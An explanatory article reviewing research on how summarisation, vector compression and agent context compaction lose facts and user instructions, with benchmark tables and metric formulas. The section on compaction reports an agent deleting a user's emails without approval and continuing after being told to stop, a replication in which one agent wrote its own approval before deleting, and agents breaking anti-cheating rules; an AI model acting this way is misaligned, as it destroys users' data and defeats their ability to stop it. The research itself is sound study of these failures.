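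Arbuzov and colleagues then asked multiple-choice questions about the originals and the rewrites. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell by 3.4 percentage points on main facts and 9.5 on fine details such as exact numbers and conditions. The real losses are probably somewhat larger, since a reader missing a fact can still guess correctly one time in four. In one rewrite, a deadline of "30 calendar days" became "30D", which could also mean business days. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) likewise states that compression discards specific values, edge cases and exceptions first.

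A tighter length limit can also make a compressor look more faithful than it is. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), the unfaithfulness rate of Llama-70B's summaries fell from 9.0% to 5.6% when their length was limited. The paper acknowledges that a shorter summary has fewer places for errors. A model can therefore improve its score by leaving things out if the score counts only false statements.

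### Instructions to shorten and to summarise

No published experiment seems to have had models summarise a text and also shorten it without changing its meaning, kept both versions the same length, and then checked which claims survived. In *ConCISE*, Ghafari, Kol and colleagues (2025) had models summarise answers and, separately, prune their non-essential words, and another model judged whether each version kept the meaning. But they used the results to measure wordiness and didn't report how often each type of version passed.

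Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, compared two prompts for condensing text to almost the same length. They used GPT-5.4-mini to condense the management discussions in 300 quarterly company filings to about 4% of their length. One prompt was to give the facts the model judged most material, and the other was to keep the comparisons, caveats and offsetting signals that a reader needs to interpret each point. Two other models then read the original or a condensed version and rated the company's prospects as bad, neutral or good.

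The judgement changed for 31.5% of the filings with the first prompt and 21.2% with the second. Some of these changes are noise, because rereading the original changed the judgement 7.0% of the time. On transcripts of earnings calls, the second prompt reduced the changes only from 24.9% to 22.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Missing context seems to be one reason for the changed judgements. Facts that put others in context made up 25% of the filings but only 9% of what the first prompt preserved. Lee and colleagues added the missing context back to condensed filings that had changed the judgement. This restored the original judgement in 37% of them, compared with 16 to 19% when they added the same number of random or routine facts instead. Both prompts still asked for a selection, so this compares two ways to summarise. It shows that a model can keep more of the qualifications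 without writing more if the prompt asks for them.

Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts*, used instructions closer to shortening and summarising. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash shorten step-by-step solutions to problems. In one prompt, they told it to remove only redundant words, without merging or deleting steps. In another, they told it to keep the key information needed to solve the problem. They then trained small models on the shortened solutions and tested how well those models solved new problems.

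In mathematics, the prompt that preserved every step gave the best results under strong compression. On general questions, the key-information prompt did as well or better, perhaps because it removed distracting material. Accuracy typically changed little over a wide range of lengths and then fell sharply. But these scores measure how useful the solutions were for training, and a solution can still be useful after losing many of its claims.

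When the target was half the original length, the step-preserving prompt produced texts at 76% of the original, and looser prompts produced texts at 57 to 61%. Some of the step-preserving prompt's advantage in mathematics may therefore come from keeping more text. A direct comparison of shortening and summarising would have the same problem, because a model that follows an instruction to drop nothing will often exceed a tight limit, and one that meets the limit may have to drop something.

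## When a larger model reconstructs a text less faithfully

Some compressors turn a passage into a short list of vectors (long rows of numbers) that only another model can read, rather than into a shorter text. *When Less is More* (2026) tested nine of these compressors, ranging from 0.6 billion to 90 billion parameters. The largest kept less of a passage's meaning than the medium-sized ones, even though the texts rebuilt from their vectors shared about as many words with the originals.

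### How a passage becomes vectors

The system has two models, a compressor and a decoder, and works on segments of 256 tokens:

1. The compressor reads a segment followed by a few placeholder tokens.
2. While processing them, it produces a vector for each placeholder that mixes in information from the whole segment. The system keeps these vectors and discards the text.
3. A small converter puts the vectors into the form that the decoder takes as input.
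4. The decoder writes the segment out again from the vectors alone.

Here, the compression rate is the number of tokens in the segment, L, divided by the number of vectors, M (ρ = L/M). A segment becomes 64 vectors at 4×, 16 at 16×, and four at 64×. These rates aren't comparable with those for shortened text, because a token is one choice from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 entries, while a vector contains thousands of numbers. Sixteen vectors can therefore hold far more than 16 words. *In-context Autoencoder for Context Compression in a Large Language Model* (2023) describes an early system of this type that could rebuild passages of up to 300 tokens almost perfectly from 128 vectors. Its mistakes included small rewordings, such as "The results prove" becoming "The experimental evidence proves".

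Training penalises the compressor when the decoder gives the correct next token a low probability, both while rebuilding the segment and while continuing into the next. The continuation task is meant to make the vectors useful for more than copying. Li, McLeish and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale*, found that a compressor trained only to rebuild text did so almost perfectly but failed at every other task. A compressor trained only on continuation tended to lose exact details.

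*When Less is More* used the same decoder in all its main experiments, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The decoder was frozen, meaning that training changed only the compressor and the converter. The compressors came from two model families, Qwen3 and Llama 3.2.

### Replaced facts and changed relations

The researchers describe two ways a rebuilt text can be fluent but wrong. In "knowledge overwriting", something the models learned in training replaces a fact from the source. A white strawberry becomes red, or a blue-banded bee becomes a honey bee. In "semantic drift", the rebuilt text changes how things relate to each other, so that "Alice hit Bob" becomes "Bob hit Alice". In the original bee passage, a bee shakes pollen loose from flowers, but in a large compressor's version, the flower shakes pollen onto bees.

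Man and colleagues used invented names so that models couldn't fill in lost facts from their training. For the same reason, *When Less is More* used 1,954 passages with altered facts, such as one in which Einstein was born in France. Each passage has a multiple-choice question about the altered fact, and the options are the passage's answer and plausible real-world answers. A model that picks France must have got that answer from the passage.

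To test relations, the researchers had another model, DeepSeek-R1, write 20 questions about each of 1,047 passages. The questions fall into seven kinds, and the table shows the percentage that each of two Qwen3 compressors got right on web passages at 16×.

| Kind of question | What it asks for | 4B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main topic | The central subject | 82 | 60 |
| List | The exact items in a list | 84 | 57 |
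| Verb phrase | The exact action or relationship | 79 | 60 |
| Link | A stated cause, contrast or purpose | 74 | 51 |
| Reference | What "it" or "these" refers to | 78 | 54 |
| Role | Who did something, or to whom | 87 | 61 |
| Qualifier | A limit, degree or category | 90 | 59 |

The larger compressor fell furthest behind the smaller one on qualifiers, which models often drop when they shorten text. But it also did 23 points worse on the main topic. Reversals like Alice and Bob's, though the most striking errors, can't account for most of this gap.

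The questions also test exact wording. If a question has an answer in the passage, the correct answer is copied from it word for word, so a rebuilt text that replaces "car" with "automobile" can fail despite meaning the same. The researchers intended this, because they count any change to the original words as lost information. Their test is therefore stricter than a test of faithful shortening, which allows rewording.

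The two tests form a benchmark called CoFiBench. The researchers removed passages on which all five Qwen3 compressors scored above 80%. This leaves the harder cases, so the differences between models are probably larger than on ordinary passages.

### Results by size

In the next table, BLEU measures how many short word sequences the rebuilt text shares with the original, and identical texts score 1. "Facts" is the average accuracy on the altered passages, and "relations" is the average accuracy on the seven kinds of question.

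| Compressor | BLEU, 16× | Facts, 16× | Relations, 16× | BLEU, 64× | Facts, 64× | Relations, 64× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
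| Llama-1B | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Llama-3B | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| Llama-11B | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Llama-90B | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.28 |

At 16×, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-4B have nearly the same BLEU score, but the larger model is 16 points worse on facts and 17 points worse on relations. Llama-90B has a higher BLEU score than Llama-3B but is 17 points worse on facts and 23 points worse on relations. The gap is already large at 4×, where Qwen3-32B scores 0.74 on facts and 0.69 on relations, compared with 0.84 and 0.83 for Qwen3-4B.

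At 64×, though, the smallest compressors do clearly worse than those with three or four billion parameters, and Qwen3-0.6B gets no more facts right than Qwen3-32B. At 16×, the Qwen3 models up to 8B score almost the same on facts. So the evidence that larger models do worse comes mainly from Qwen3-32B, Llama-11B and Llama-90B.

An experiment that used questions from two existing collections instead of CoFiBench also supports the size result. A model answered questions after reading passages that the system had compressed at 4× and rebuilt. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, it scored 33.3 out of 100 with the original passages and 9.1 with none. With rebuilt passages, its score fell steadily as the compressor grew, from 24.1 for Qwen3-0.6B to 14.6 for Qwen3-32B. On questions about scientific papers, the decline was smaller, from 28.9 to 23.9.

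### Whether the decoder explains the result

A decoder with 8 billion parameters might be too weak to use everything a 32-billion-parameter compressor puts into its vectors. To check this, the researchers tried other decoders at 16×. The table averages their results as before.

| Compressor | Decoder | Facts | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Llama 8B | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-32B | Llama 8B | 0.67 | 0.66 |
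| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-4B | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B | 0.69 | 0.63 |

Replacing the 32B compressor's Llama decoder with a 32B decoder raised its score on facts by two points and lowered its score on relations by three. It still did worse than the 4B compressor with a 4B decoder, so too small a decoder is unlikely to be the main reason the larger compressor is less faithful.

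The decoder still affects the size of the gap. The 4B compressor leads by 16 or 17 points with the Llama decoder but only about 10 with the Qwen3-4B decoder. The paper doesn't pair the 4B compressor with the 32B decoder, which would be the most direct comparison.

The compressor and decoder may also work less well together if they learned from different data before this training. In *Data Distribution Matters*, Lv, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on different mixtures of web text, code and mathematics, then paired them as compressors and frozen decoders. When tested on web text, a pair trained on web text scored 42.1 out of 100 on BLEU. The score fell to 34.7 when only the compressor had instead been trained mostly on code, mathematics and scientific papers, and to 27.0 when only the decoder had. Such a mismatch might hurt a Qwen3 compressor paired with a Llama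 decoder, but it can't fully explain the decline, because Llama compressors show the same decline with a Llama decoder.

Lv and colleagues also found that larger compressors improved BLEU, from 22.3 at 200 million parameters to 30.8 at 1 billion. They tested only small compressors and measured only overlap, so this result doesn't contradict *When Less is More*.

None of the decoder swaps tests what happens when the decoder is trained alongside the compressor. In early experiments, Li and colleagues found that systems with a frozen decoder did substantially worse than systems that continued training both models. A large compressor may produce vectors that a frozen decoder decodes poorly but a trained one could learn to use.

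### Other doubts about the effect of size

All nine compressors used the same learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes a model. Large models often need a lower rate than small ones, so a rate that suited Qwen3-4B may have been too high for the 32B and 90B models. The researchers varied the balance between rebuilding and continuing the text, but they report this only for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, neither of which had the problem. The two largest Llama models also differ from the smaller ones in more than size, because they were designed to handle both images and text, and the researchers removed the image part.

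One result at 4× is hard to explain. Qwen3-32B has a higher BLEU score than the 4B model (0.97 versus 0.94), but it answers only 60% of the questions about web passages correctly, while the 4B model answers 87% correctly. A score of 0.97 allows only about one to three wrong words in every hundred, which seems too few to make 40% of the answers wrong. However, the BLEU scores come from a much broader sample of web text, while the questions cover passages selected for difficulty. BLEU scores for those passages would show whether Qwen3-32B rebuilds them almost word for word and still gets so many answers wrong.

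The experiments are good evidence that making a compressor larger can reduce fidelity under this training method, but weaker evidence that size itself is the cause. Testing whether the largest compressors can match the fidelity of smaller ones would require tuning the training separately for each size and training the decoder too.

### The researchers' explanation

The paper relates the two kinds of error to two measurements. For replaced facts, it uses effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions over which a set of vectors spreads. If pᵢ is direction i's share of the total spread,

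$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

The effective rank is 10 if ten directions have equal shares, and close to 1 if one direction has nearly everything. It rose from 857 for Qwen3-0.6B to 1,169 for Qwen3-32B. The researchers think that larger compressors encode a wider range of related ideas, which makes it easier for a common fact, such as strawberries being red, to replace the unusual one in the source.

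But larger models also have longer vectors, with more directions available. As a share of those directions, the effective rank fell from about 84% to 23%. So whether large compressors spread information more widely depends on whether one measures effective rank in absolute terms or as a share of the available directions.

The researchers also removed the weakest directions from Qwen3-8B's vectors. Light trimming raised the model's accuracy on one set of altered facts from 89.3% to 91.0%, and on relations in web passages from 72.9% to 74.5%. This closed about a third of the gap to Qwen3-4B on facts and a sixth on relations. Heavier trimming made both scores much worse. Excess spread may be part of the problem, at least for the 8B model.

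For changed relations, the paper uses conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain the decoder is about each next word, given the vectors and the correct preceding words. After "Alice hit", the entropy is close to zero if the decoder gives "Bob" a 99% probability, and one bit if it gives "Bob" and "Carol" 50% each. The decoder was more uncertain with vectors from larger compressors than with those from medium-sized ones, and accuracy on relations was lower when uncertainty was higher.

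This is a little puzzling because the larger compressors also reached a lower training loss, which normally means the decoder predicts the correct words better. They may have improved mostly at continuing the text, which also counts towards the loss. The researchers describe both measurements as diagnostic and don't claim that they fully establish a cause.

The measurements also don't show which model supplies the wrong fact. The compressor could encode "red" in the vectors, or it could leave the colour vague and the decoder could fill in the usual one. The main experiments used the same decoder for every compressor size, so the difference between sizes must start with the compressor. But the decoder has also learned that strawberries are usually red, and the entropy results are consistent with it filling gaps.

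### Facts recovered from a single vector

Much stronger compression loses most specific facts. *Understanding and Improving Information Preservation in Prompt Compression for LLMs* (Łajewska, Hardalov and colleagues, 2025) studied xRAG, a method that turns a whole passage into one vector. xRAG takes the vector from a model designed to find documents on similar topics and trains only a small bridge between that model and the decoder. The researchers prompted the decoder, Mistral-7B, to restate the passage, then checked which names, places, dates and numbers reappeared.

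The general topic usually survived, but only 28% of these details did in passages from outside the training data. Places survived most often, at 39%, and dates least often, at 22%. In one case, the source says that a singer married the composer Nikos Karvelas in May 1983. The rebuilt text gives the date as May 1985 and also calls him a lyricist.

Another passage is about the motel chain Motel 6, which began advertising on the radio in 1986 with the writer Tom Bodett and the line "we'll leave the light on for you". The rebuilt version drops Bodett and dates the slogan to 1962, the year the chain opened. This looks like another case of prior knowledge replacing the source, though one example can't establish that.

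These figures may understate what the vector contains. Łajewska and colleagues found that different prompts produced very different restatements, so a detail missing from one might still be in the vector.

The researchers retrained the bridge on single sentences, then on longer passages with one vector for each sentence, keeping the same models on either side. With one vector per sentence, the share of details recovered rose from 13% to 50%, and the share of numbers from 9% to 50%. However, the retrained system's answers to questions were often less well supported by the source.

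A system can also keep the original text and reopen it to look up exact details. Li and colleagues gave their model a compressed version of a long document and a tool for retrieving any segment in full. At 16× compression, the tool substantially improved the model's ability to find specific facts.

### Why larger models can still be better at shortening text

When models write ordinary text, larger ones often keep more of the original, as Man and colleagues found within the Qwen3 family. This needn't conflict with the results for vectors, because the tasks are very different.

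A model that shortens text can copy "white strawberry" word for word, so any reader will see "white". It also uses skills it already has, such as understanding the passage and recognising which details a question needs, and larger models tend to be better at both. A compressor that produces vectors has to learn a new code during training and cannot copy a word directly into it. The decoder then has to reconstruct the word from the code, and may produce a more familiar one.

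*When Less is More* limits its conclusions to systems of this kind and says that methods which select or copy text may behave differently. Its results are therefore no reason to prefer a small model for condensing a report. Larger models can also replace an unusual fact with a familiar one when they write text, but an editor can find that error by comparing the short version with the source, which isn't possible when the short version is a vector.

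## User instructions lost when agents shorten their own history

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, wrote on X that an AI agent had started deleting her emails although she had told it to wait for her approval. An agent is a language model that can take actions, in this case by running commands on her Mac mini. Hers ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that people use to manage inboxes and calendars. Yue said the agent had lost her instruction during compaction, which replaces an agent's long working history with a shorter version.

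In posts that Willison (2026) reproduces, she wrote that she had asked the agent to check the inbox and propose emails to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". The same kind of request had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. According to Fortune (2026), she called moving from the test inbox to the real one a "rookie mistake".

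### Yue's account and the evidence for it

A screenshot that Yue posted shows the agent running commands, one labelled a "nuclear option", to clear old emails. It also shows her telling the agent three times between 6:01 and 6:03 pm to stop. She then ran to the computer and ended the program.

The cause is less certain. The screenshot doesn't show what the agent's history contained after compaction, and nobody seems to have published that. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes the explanation to Yue and lists a single press article. Yue herself was unsure. Before the incident, she had deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying "Maybe I missed something".

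Losing the first instruction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after she told it to stop. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that the agent later apologised and described what had happened, but a model's account of its own mistake is weak evidence of the cause.

### How compaction works

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. An agent's history contains the user's messages, the model's replies and everything its tools return, such as the full text of each email, so a long task can fill the window. Compaction then makes room:

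1. The program that runs the agent compares the length of the history with a set trigger. In Anthropic's *Compaction*, a guide for developers, the default is 150,000 tokens.
2. When the history reaches the trigger, the program gives it to a model with a prompt asking for a summary.
3. The summary replaces the history.
4. The agent continues from the summary.

If H is the history, ℓ(H) its length in tokens, L the model's limit, α the fraction of the limit that serves as the trigger, and C the compactor, then

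$$\text{if } \ell(H) \geq \alpha L, \text{ replace } H \text{ with } C(H)$$

With a limit of 128,000 tokens and α = 0.8, compaction starts at about 102,000 tokens. Some systems keep the latest messages word for word alongside the summary. OpenClaw's documentation describes this, and Anthropic's *Compaction overview* lists it as an option.

In the second step, the model is prompted to write a summary that lets the work continue. Under Anthropic's default prompt, the summary should include anything helpful, including "the state, next steps, learnings etc.", but the prompt doesn't mention the user's rules. A progress note such as "Checked 250 emails, 140 of them newsletters" is clearly useful for the next step. The rule "Don't act until I tell you to" is neither progress nor a next step, and the agent can keep working without it, because it matters only when the agent is about to do what the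 user has forbidden.

A faithful shortening would have to keep the rule, but compaction usually shortens the text too much to be faithful. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found that summaries of 100,000-token histories were on average 182 times shorter than the originals. The general models in KEEP-Bench lost a lot of required evidence when they shortened passages by a factor of only 12 to 30.

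### Recreating the inbox case

Wang and colleagues built an inbox of 460 emails, or about 157,000 tokens. They asked an agent to go through it and suggest what to delete, adding "don't act until I tell you to". The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. It could delete emails without a separate approval step, so only the instruction prevented it from doing so. Its history was compacted once, when it passed 100,000 tokens. The agent then received the summary and a message such as "Keep going.", which didn't authorise any deletion.

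In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, it deleted emails in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had lost the rule. When the researchers restated the rule in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell to 13.

The summary kept the rule in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions without the rule (37%) and in two of the 25 with it (8%). These percentages are less precise than 100 sessions would suggest, because the sessions came from only 20 summaries, five of which kept the rule. The researchers ran the agent up to compaction 20 times and continued each run with five different messages.

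Restating the rule gives the best evidence that losing it caused deletions, because deletions fell by more than half while the summaries and the inbox stayed the same. But the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions, which is a lot given that it had just read the rule. In one, the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while calling the delete command, and eventually deleted eight emails.

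The summaries may also have contributed to these failures by misdescribing the task. In one session that Wang and colleagues reproduce, the user had asked only for suggestions, but the summary dropped the rule and described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. The history doesn't entail that description, so it fails even the one-way test for a summary, and adding the rule back doesn't correct it.

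The experiment shows that compaction can cause the failure Yue described, but not that it did in her case. Her agent may have used a different model, and OpenClaw normally keeps recent messages, whereas the agent in the experiment had only the summary and the new message.

### How many rules survive

The wider test by Wang and colleagues covers what they call side constraints, which are instructions about how to do a task that apply until the user changes them. They wrote 15 such rules, including drafting emails without sending them, searching the web before answering and using metric units. They put one rule in the first user message of each history and had GPT-5.4 judge whether the summary still stated it. GPT-5.4 agreed with a human on all 50 summaries that both checked.

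The histories came from agents using tools, an agent doing online research, and people chatting with ChatGPT. The table shows the percentage of rules that survived, with the name of the summarising prompt in brackets. The "Pi" prompt, which OpenClaw uses, has a heading for the user's constraints and preferences.

| Compactor | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
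| LLMLingua-2 (deletes words) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B (Anthropic) | 12.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-30B (Anthropic) | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b (Anthropic) | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b (Pi) | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (Anthropic) | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (Pi) | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |

The paper reports that compactors retain 17% of rules on average, which matches the plain average of these 24 results but describes none of them well. A compactor that keeps only the last five turns is bound to lose a rule from the first message. The open-weight language models kept about 9% of rules on average and GPT-5.4-mini about 50%, even though its histories were more than twice as long. With the right prompt, GPT-5.4-mini kept nearly every rule in research histories, so compaction doesn't have to lose them.

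The chat results probably exaggerate the problem. To reach 100,000 tokens, the researchers joined about 128 separate conversations into each history. Every rule began with "For the rest of this session", but a compactor might still treat an instruction from the first conversation as irrelevant by the last. But each research history at 100,000 tokens was a single task, and the open-weight models still lost at least 80% of the rules.

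Invented rules may also be easier to ignore than rules that matter for the work. Wang and colleagues therefore collected 126 real constraints from reports of software problems that coding agents had worked on. No compactor kept more than 28.6% of them. Keeping only the last five turns preserved 17.5%, because the agents had sometimes restated a constraint while working.

To see how lost rules affect behaviour, the researchers gave gpt-oss-120b requests that tested six of the rules. After compaction, the model obeyed the rule in 31.8% of the responses that the judge could classify, barely more than the 27.8% when it had never received the rule. For example, it sent an email that the user had wanted only as a draft. With the full history, it obeyed in 73.4%, so a long history makes the model less likely to follow a rule even without compaction. When the researchers added the rule after the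 summary, it obeyed in 99.7%.

### Length, position, repetition and wording

Rules survived much more often in short histories. For tool use, the best retention was about 90% at 10,000 tokens. Summaries hardly grow as the history gets longer. With the Pi prompt, gpt-oss-120b's summaries averaged 533 tokens for a 10,000-token history and 631 for a 100,000-token one.

A rule's position seems to explain much of this effect. With the same model and prompt, 36% of rules survived when placed at the start of a 100,000-token history, 57% in the middle and 80% at the end. Halving the history raised survival to 59% for rules at the start, but only to 81% for rules at the end. Wang and colleagues conclude that a rule survives more often when it is close to the summarising prompt, which comes after the history. This makes a request like Yue's vulnerable, because the user gives the rule first and the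 agent then reads a huge inbox.

In chat histories, retention of a rule rose quickly over its first ten repetitions and levelled off at around 30.

Emphasis also helped. In tool-use histories, gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt kept 24.4% of plainly worded rules. Adding "This is an important constraint:" raised this to 38.3%, and adding "For the rest of this session" raised it to 36.3%. Using both phrases gave 37.1%, about the same as either alone. Even with these phrases, the model lost more than 60% of the rules.

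Compactors generally kept preferences, such as using metric units, more often than other kinds of rule. They generally kept rules about how to reach an answer, such as searching the web first, least often.

### Storing the rules separately

Asking the compactor to keep the rules solved only part of the problem. Wang and colleagues added a sentence to Anthropic's prompt, telling the model to preserve every standing instruction. In chat histories, retention rose from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3-30B.

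They got much better results by taking the rules out of the summary altogether:

1. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message as it arrives.
2. It decides whether the message contains an instruction that would still apply several turns later, after the user had moved on to something unrelated.
3. If so, it writes the instruction as one sentence and adds it to a list, unless the list already contains it.
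4. After each compaction, the program attaches the whole list to the end of the summary.

This list kept 93.7% of the rules in tool use, 95.1% in research and 90.3% in chat. gpt-oss-120b chose the answer that obeyed the rule on between 93.4 and 96.3% of test questions, up from about 54%, which is close to chance with two options. Reading all the user messages in a 100,000-token chat took at most about 13 seconds.

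The method probably works because the small model has a much easier task. It reads one message at a time, looks for one kind of content and has no target length. The program also never shortens the list, so a rule on it can't be lost in a later compaction. Typed lists of commitments extend this to other kinds of content.

The list did worst on rules about actions, such as waiting for approval. It kept 88.2% of them on average and 82.7% in chat. These include the rules whose loss can do the most damage. The procedure also adds rules without removing any, so if a user first writes "don't ask me to confirm" and later asks to approve every change, the list would contain both instructions.

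Users can do something similar by hand. OpenClaw has a memory file whose contents survive compaction, according to Tom's Hardware, and Yue's agent wrote her rule into it after the incident. OpenClaw can also save notes to disk just before compaction. But keeping the text isn't always enough, since 13 sessions had deletions after the rule was restated. A program that blocks actions like deleting email until the user approves them gives stronger protection, because it doesn't rely on the model remembering or obeying the rule.

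### Rules lost by stronger models

Wang and colleagues tested mostly small or open-weight models, which summarised histories that other models or people had produced. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied stronger models during their own work. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview worked for hours on reproducing machine-learning papers, rebuilding existing programs from scratch, and training small language models. The researchers triggered compaction at various points between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens.

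For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the trigger made little difference to task scores. GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run at the lowest trigger and twice at the highest, and scored about the same at both. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, did worse at reproducing papers when compaction came early, scoring 0.38 at the lowest trigger and about 0.60 at triggers of 260,000 tokens or more. Gemini rarely produced enough text to need compaction, so its results are not very informative.

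The program-rebuilding task came with three rules against cheating. The agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. These rules appeared only in the first message. A model judge checked which of the rules each summary still included.

| Model | Summaries that lost at least one rule | Summaries that lost all three | Average rules lost, out of 3 |
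|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 0% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 90% | 25% | 1.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 99% | 80% | 2.73 |

Across the models, an average of 0.92 out of three rules were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth, even though the summarising prompt included an explicit request for constraints "that should persist". Once a rule is missing from one summary, there is no source for it in the next. Similarly, a hedge rarely returns once it has been dropped from a paraphrase.

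Some of the rise may also come from a change in the mix of models. At the lowest trigger, Claude averaged about five compactions per run across the tasks, compared with 15 and 28 for the two GPT models. The summaries from the tenth compaction onwards therefore probably come mostly from the GPT models, which lose the most rules.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real sessions in which people worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction and checked whether the next summary kept each one. The summaries lost 6.2% of the specifications of what to build, 35.9% of the instructions on how to work, and 36.8% of the limits on what the agent could change or do. A second model judge was stricter overall but found the same contrast.

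Overall, 81% of these constraints survived, far more than the 17% that Wang and colleagues report. But more than a third of the 269 constraints specified what to build, and Wang and colleagues don't count those as side constraints. The judge also accepted constraints that the summary only implied, and users had written all 269 for the work at hand. Even so, about 64% of the instructions on how to work survived, so real sessions with Claude Code probably lose fewer rules than the artificial histories suggest.

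### Why good task scores hide the loss

An agent rebuilding a program saves its code to disk as it works. If a summary leaves out a function the agent has written, the agent can still find it in the files. It can also rerun the original program to see how the new one should behave. But a rule against using the internet isn't in any of those files, and an agent that has lost the rule has no reason to look for it.

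The score counts only the tests that the finished program passes, so an agent loses no points for breaking a rule and could even gain some by copying the original. Developers who compare compaction methods by task score alone could therefore unknowingly choose one that discards the user's rules.

Salle and colleagues rescored the runs, giving zero to any run that had broken a rule. The ordinary scores stayed within 0.07 of the average for the task, however many compactions a run had. The new scores fell steadily as the number of compactions rose, to 0.28 below the average in runs with 32 or more. This doesn't show that compaction caused the violations, since runs with more compactions are also longer and give the agent more chances to break a rule.

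A more direct test was inconclusive. In runs with no violation before the first compaction, agents broke a rule in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) after a summary had dropped it, and in three of 1,040 (0.3%) after a summary had kept it. In the Claude Code sessions, agents violated seven of the 24 dropped constraints that later became relevant (29%) and 26 of the 137 preserved ones (19%). Violations were more frequent after a drop in both comparisons, but either difference could be due to chance. For Claude Opus 4.6, compaction can't be the main cause of violations, because in 10 of the 12 runs that had them, the agent broke a rule before any compaction.

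The inbox experiment found a much larger effect, perhaps because its rule was relevant almost all the time. An agent sorting through hundreds of unwanted emails has a reason to delete something at every step, while an agent rebuilding a program may never need the internet.

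## Whether automatic scores recognise a faithful shortening

Researchers who test thousands of shortened texts can't compare each one with its source by hand, so they use automatic scores. A good score for faithful shortening would stay the same when only the wording changes, and fall when a claim disappears or changes. Many of the scores in use do neither reliably, and most were built for summaries or translations.

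### How the main kinds of score work

Overlap scores count the words or word sequences that two texts share. Tavakolian, Purmehdi and Baek (2026), in *Rethinking Communication Metrics*, give the formulas for the common ones. ROUGE-N is the share of the original's N-word sequences that reappear in the new text. BLEU starts from the new text's sequences instead and combines several sequence lengths. Suppose the original is "Alice hit Bob":

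| New text | Meaning | Original words found | Original word pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bob hit Alice" | Reversed | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| "Bob was hit by Alice" | The same | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |

Single-word overlap is 100% for the reversal. Word-pair overlap is 0 for both the reversal and the faithful rewording, so it doesn't distinguish them. Counting from the new text, as BLEU does, gives the reversal a higher score, because all three of its words occur in the original, compared with three of the five in the faithful rewording.

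Overlap scores also penalise brevity itself. A text half as long as the original can contain at most half of its words, so its ROUGE-1 score can't exceed 50%. BLEU multiplies its result by a brevity penalty of e^(1 − r/c), where r and c are the word counts of the original and the new text. At half the length, that caps the score at 0.37.

Embedding scores compare vectors instead of words. BERTScore gives each word a vector that depends on its context, then matches it with the most similar word in the other text. If the original has m words with vectors xᵢ, and the new text's words have vectors yⱼ, the version that measures how much of the original survives is

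$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_j \cos(x_i, y_j)$$

BERTScore gives credit for synonyms, but a small edit that reverses the meaning barely changes the score. *LexFlip* (Baral, 2026) made 373 such edits to sentences from Quebec statutes, such as replacing "must" with "may". On a scale where identical sentences score 1, one version of BERTScore gave the edited sentences 0.982 and unrelated ones 0.193. The edits lowered the score by about 2% of the gap between identical and unrelated sentences. Swapping "insurer" and "insured" lowered it by only 3.5% of that gap, on average across 13 scoring methods.

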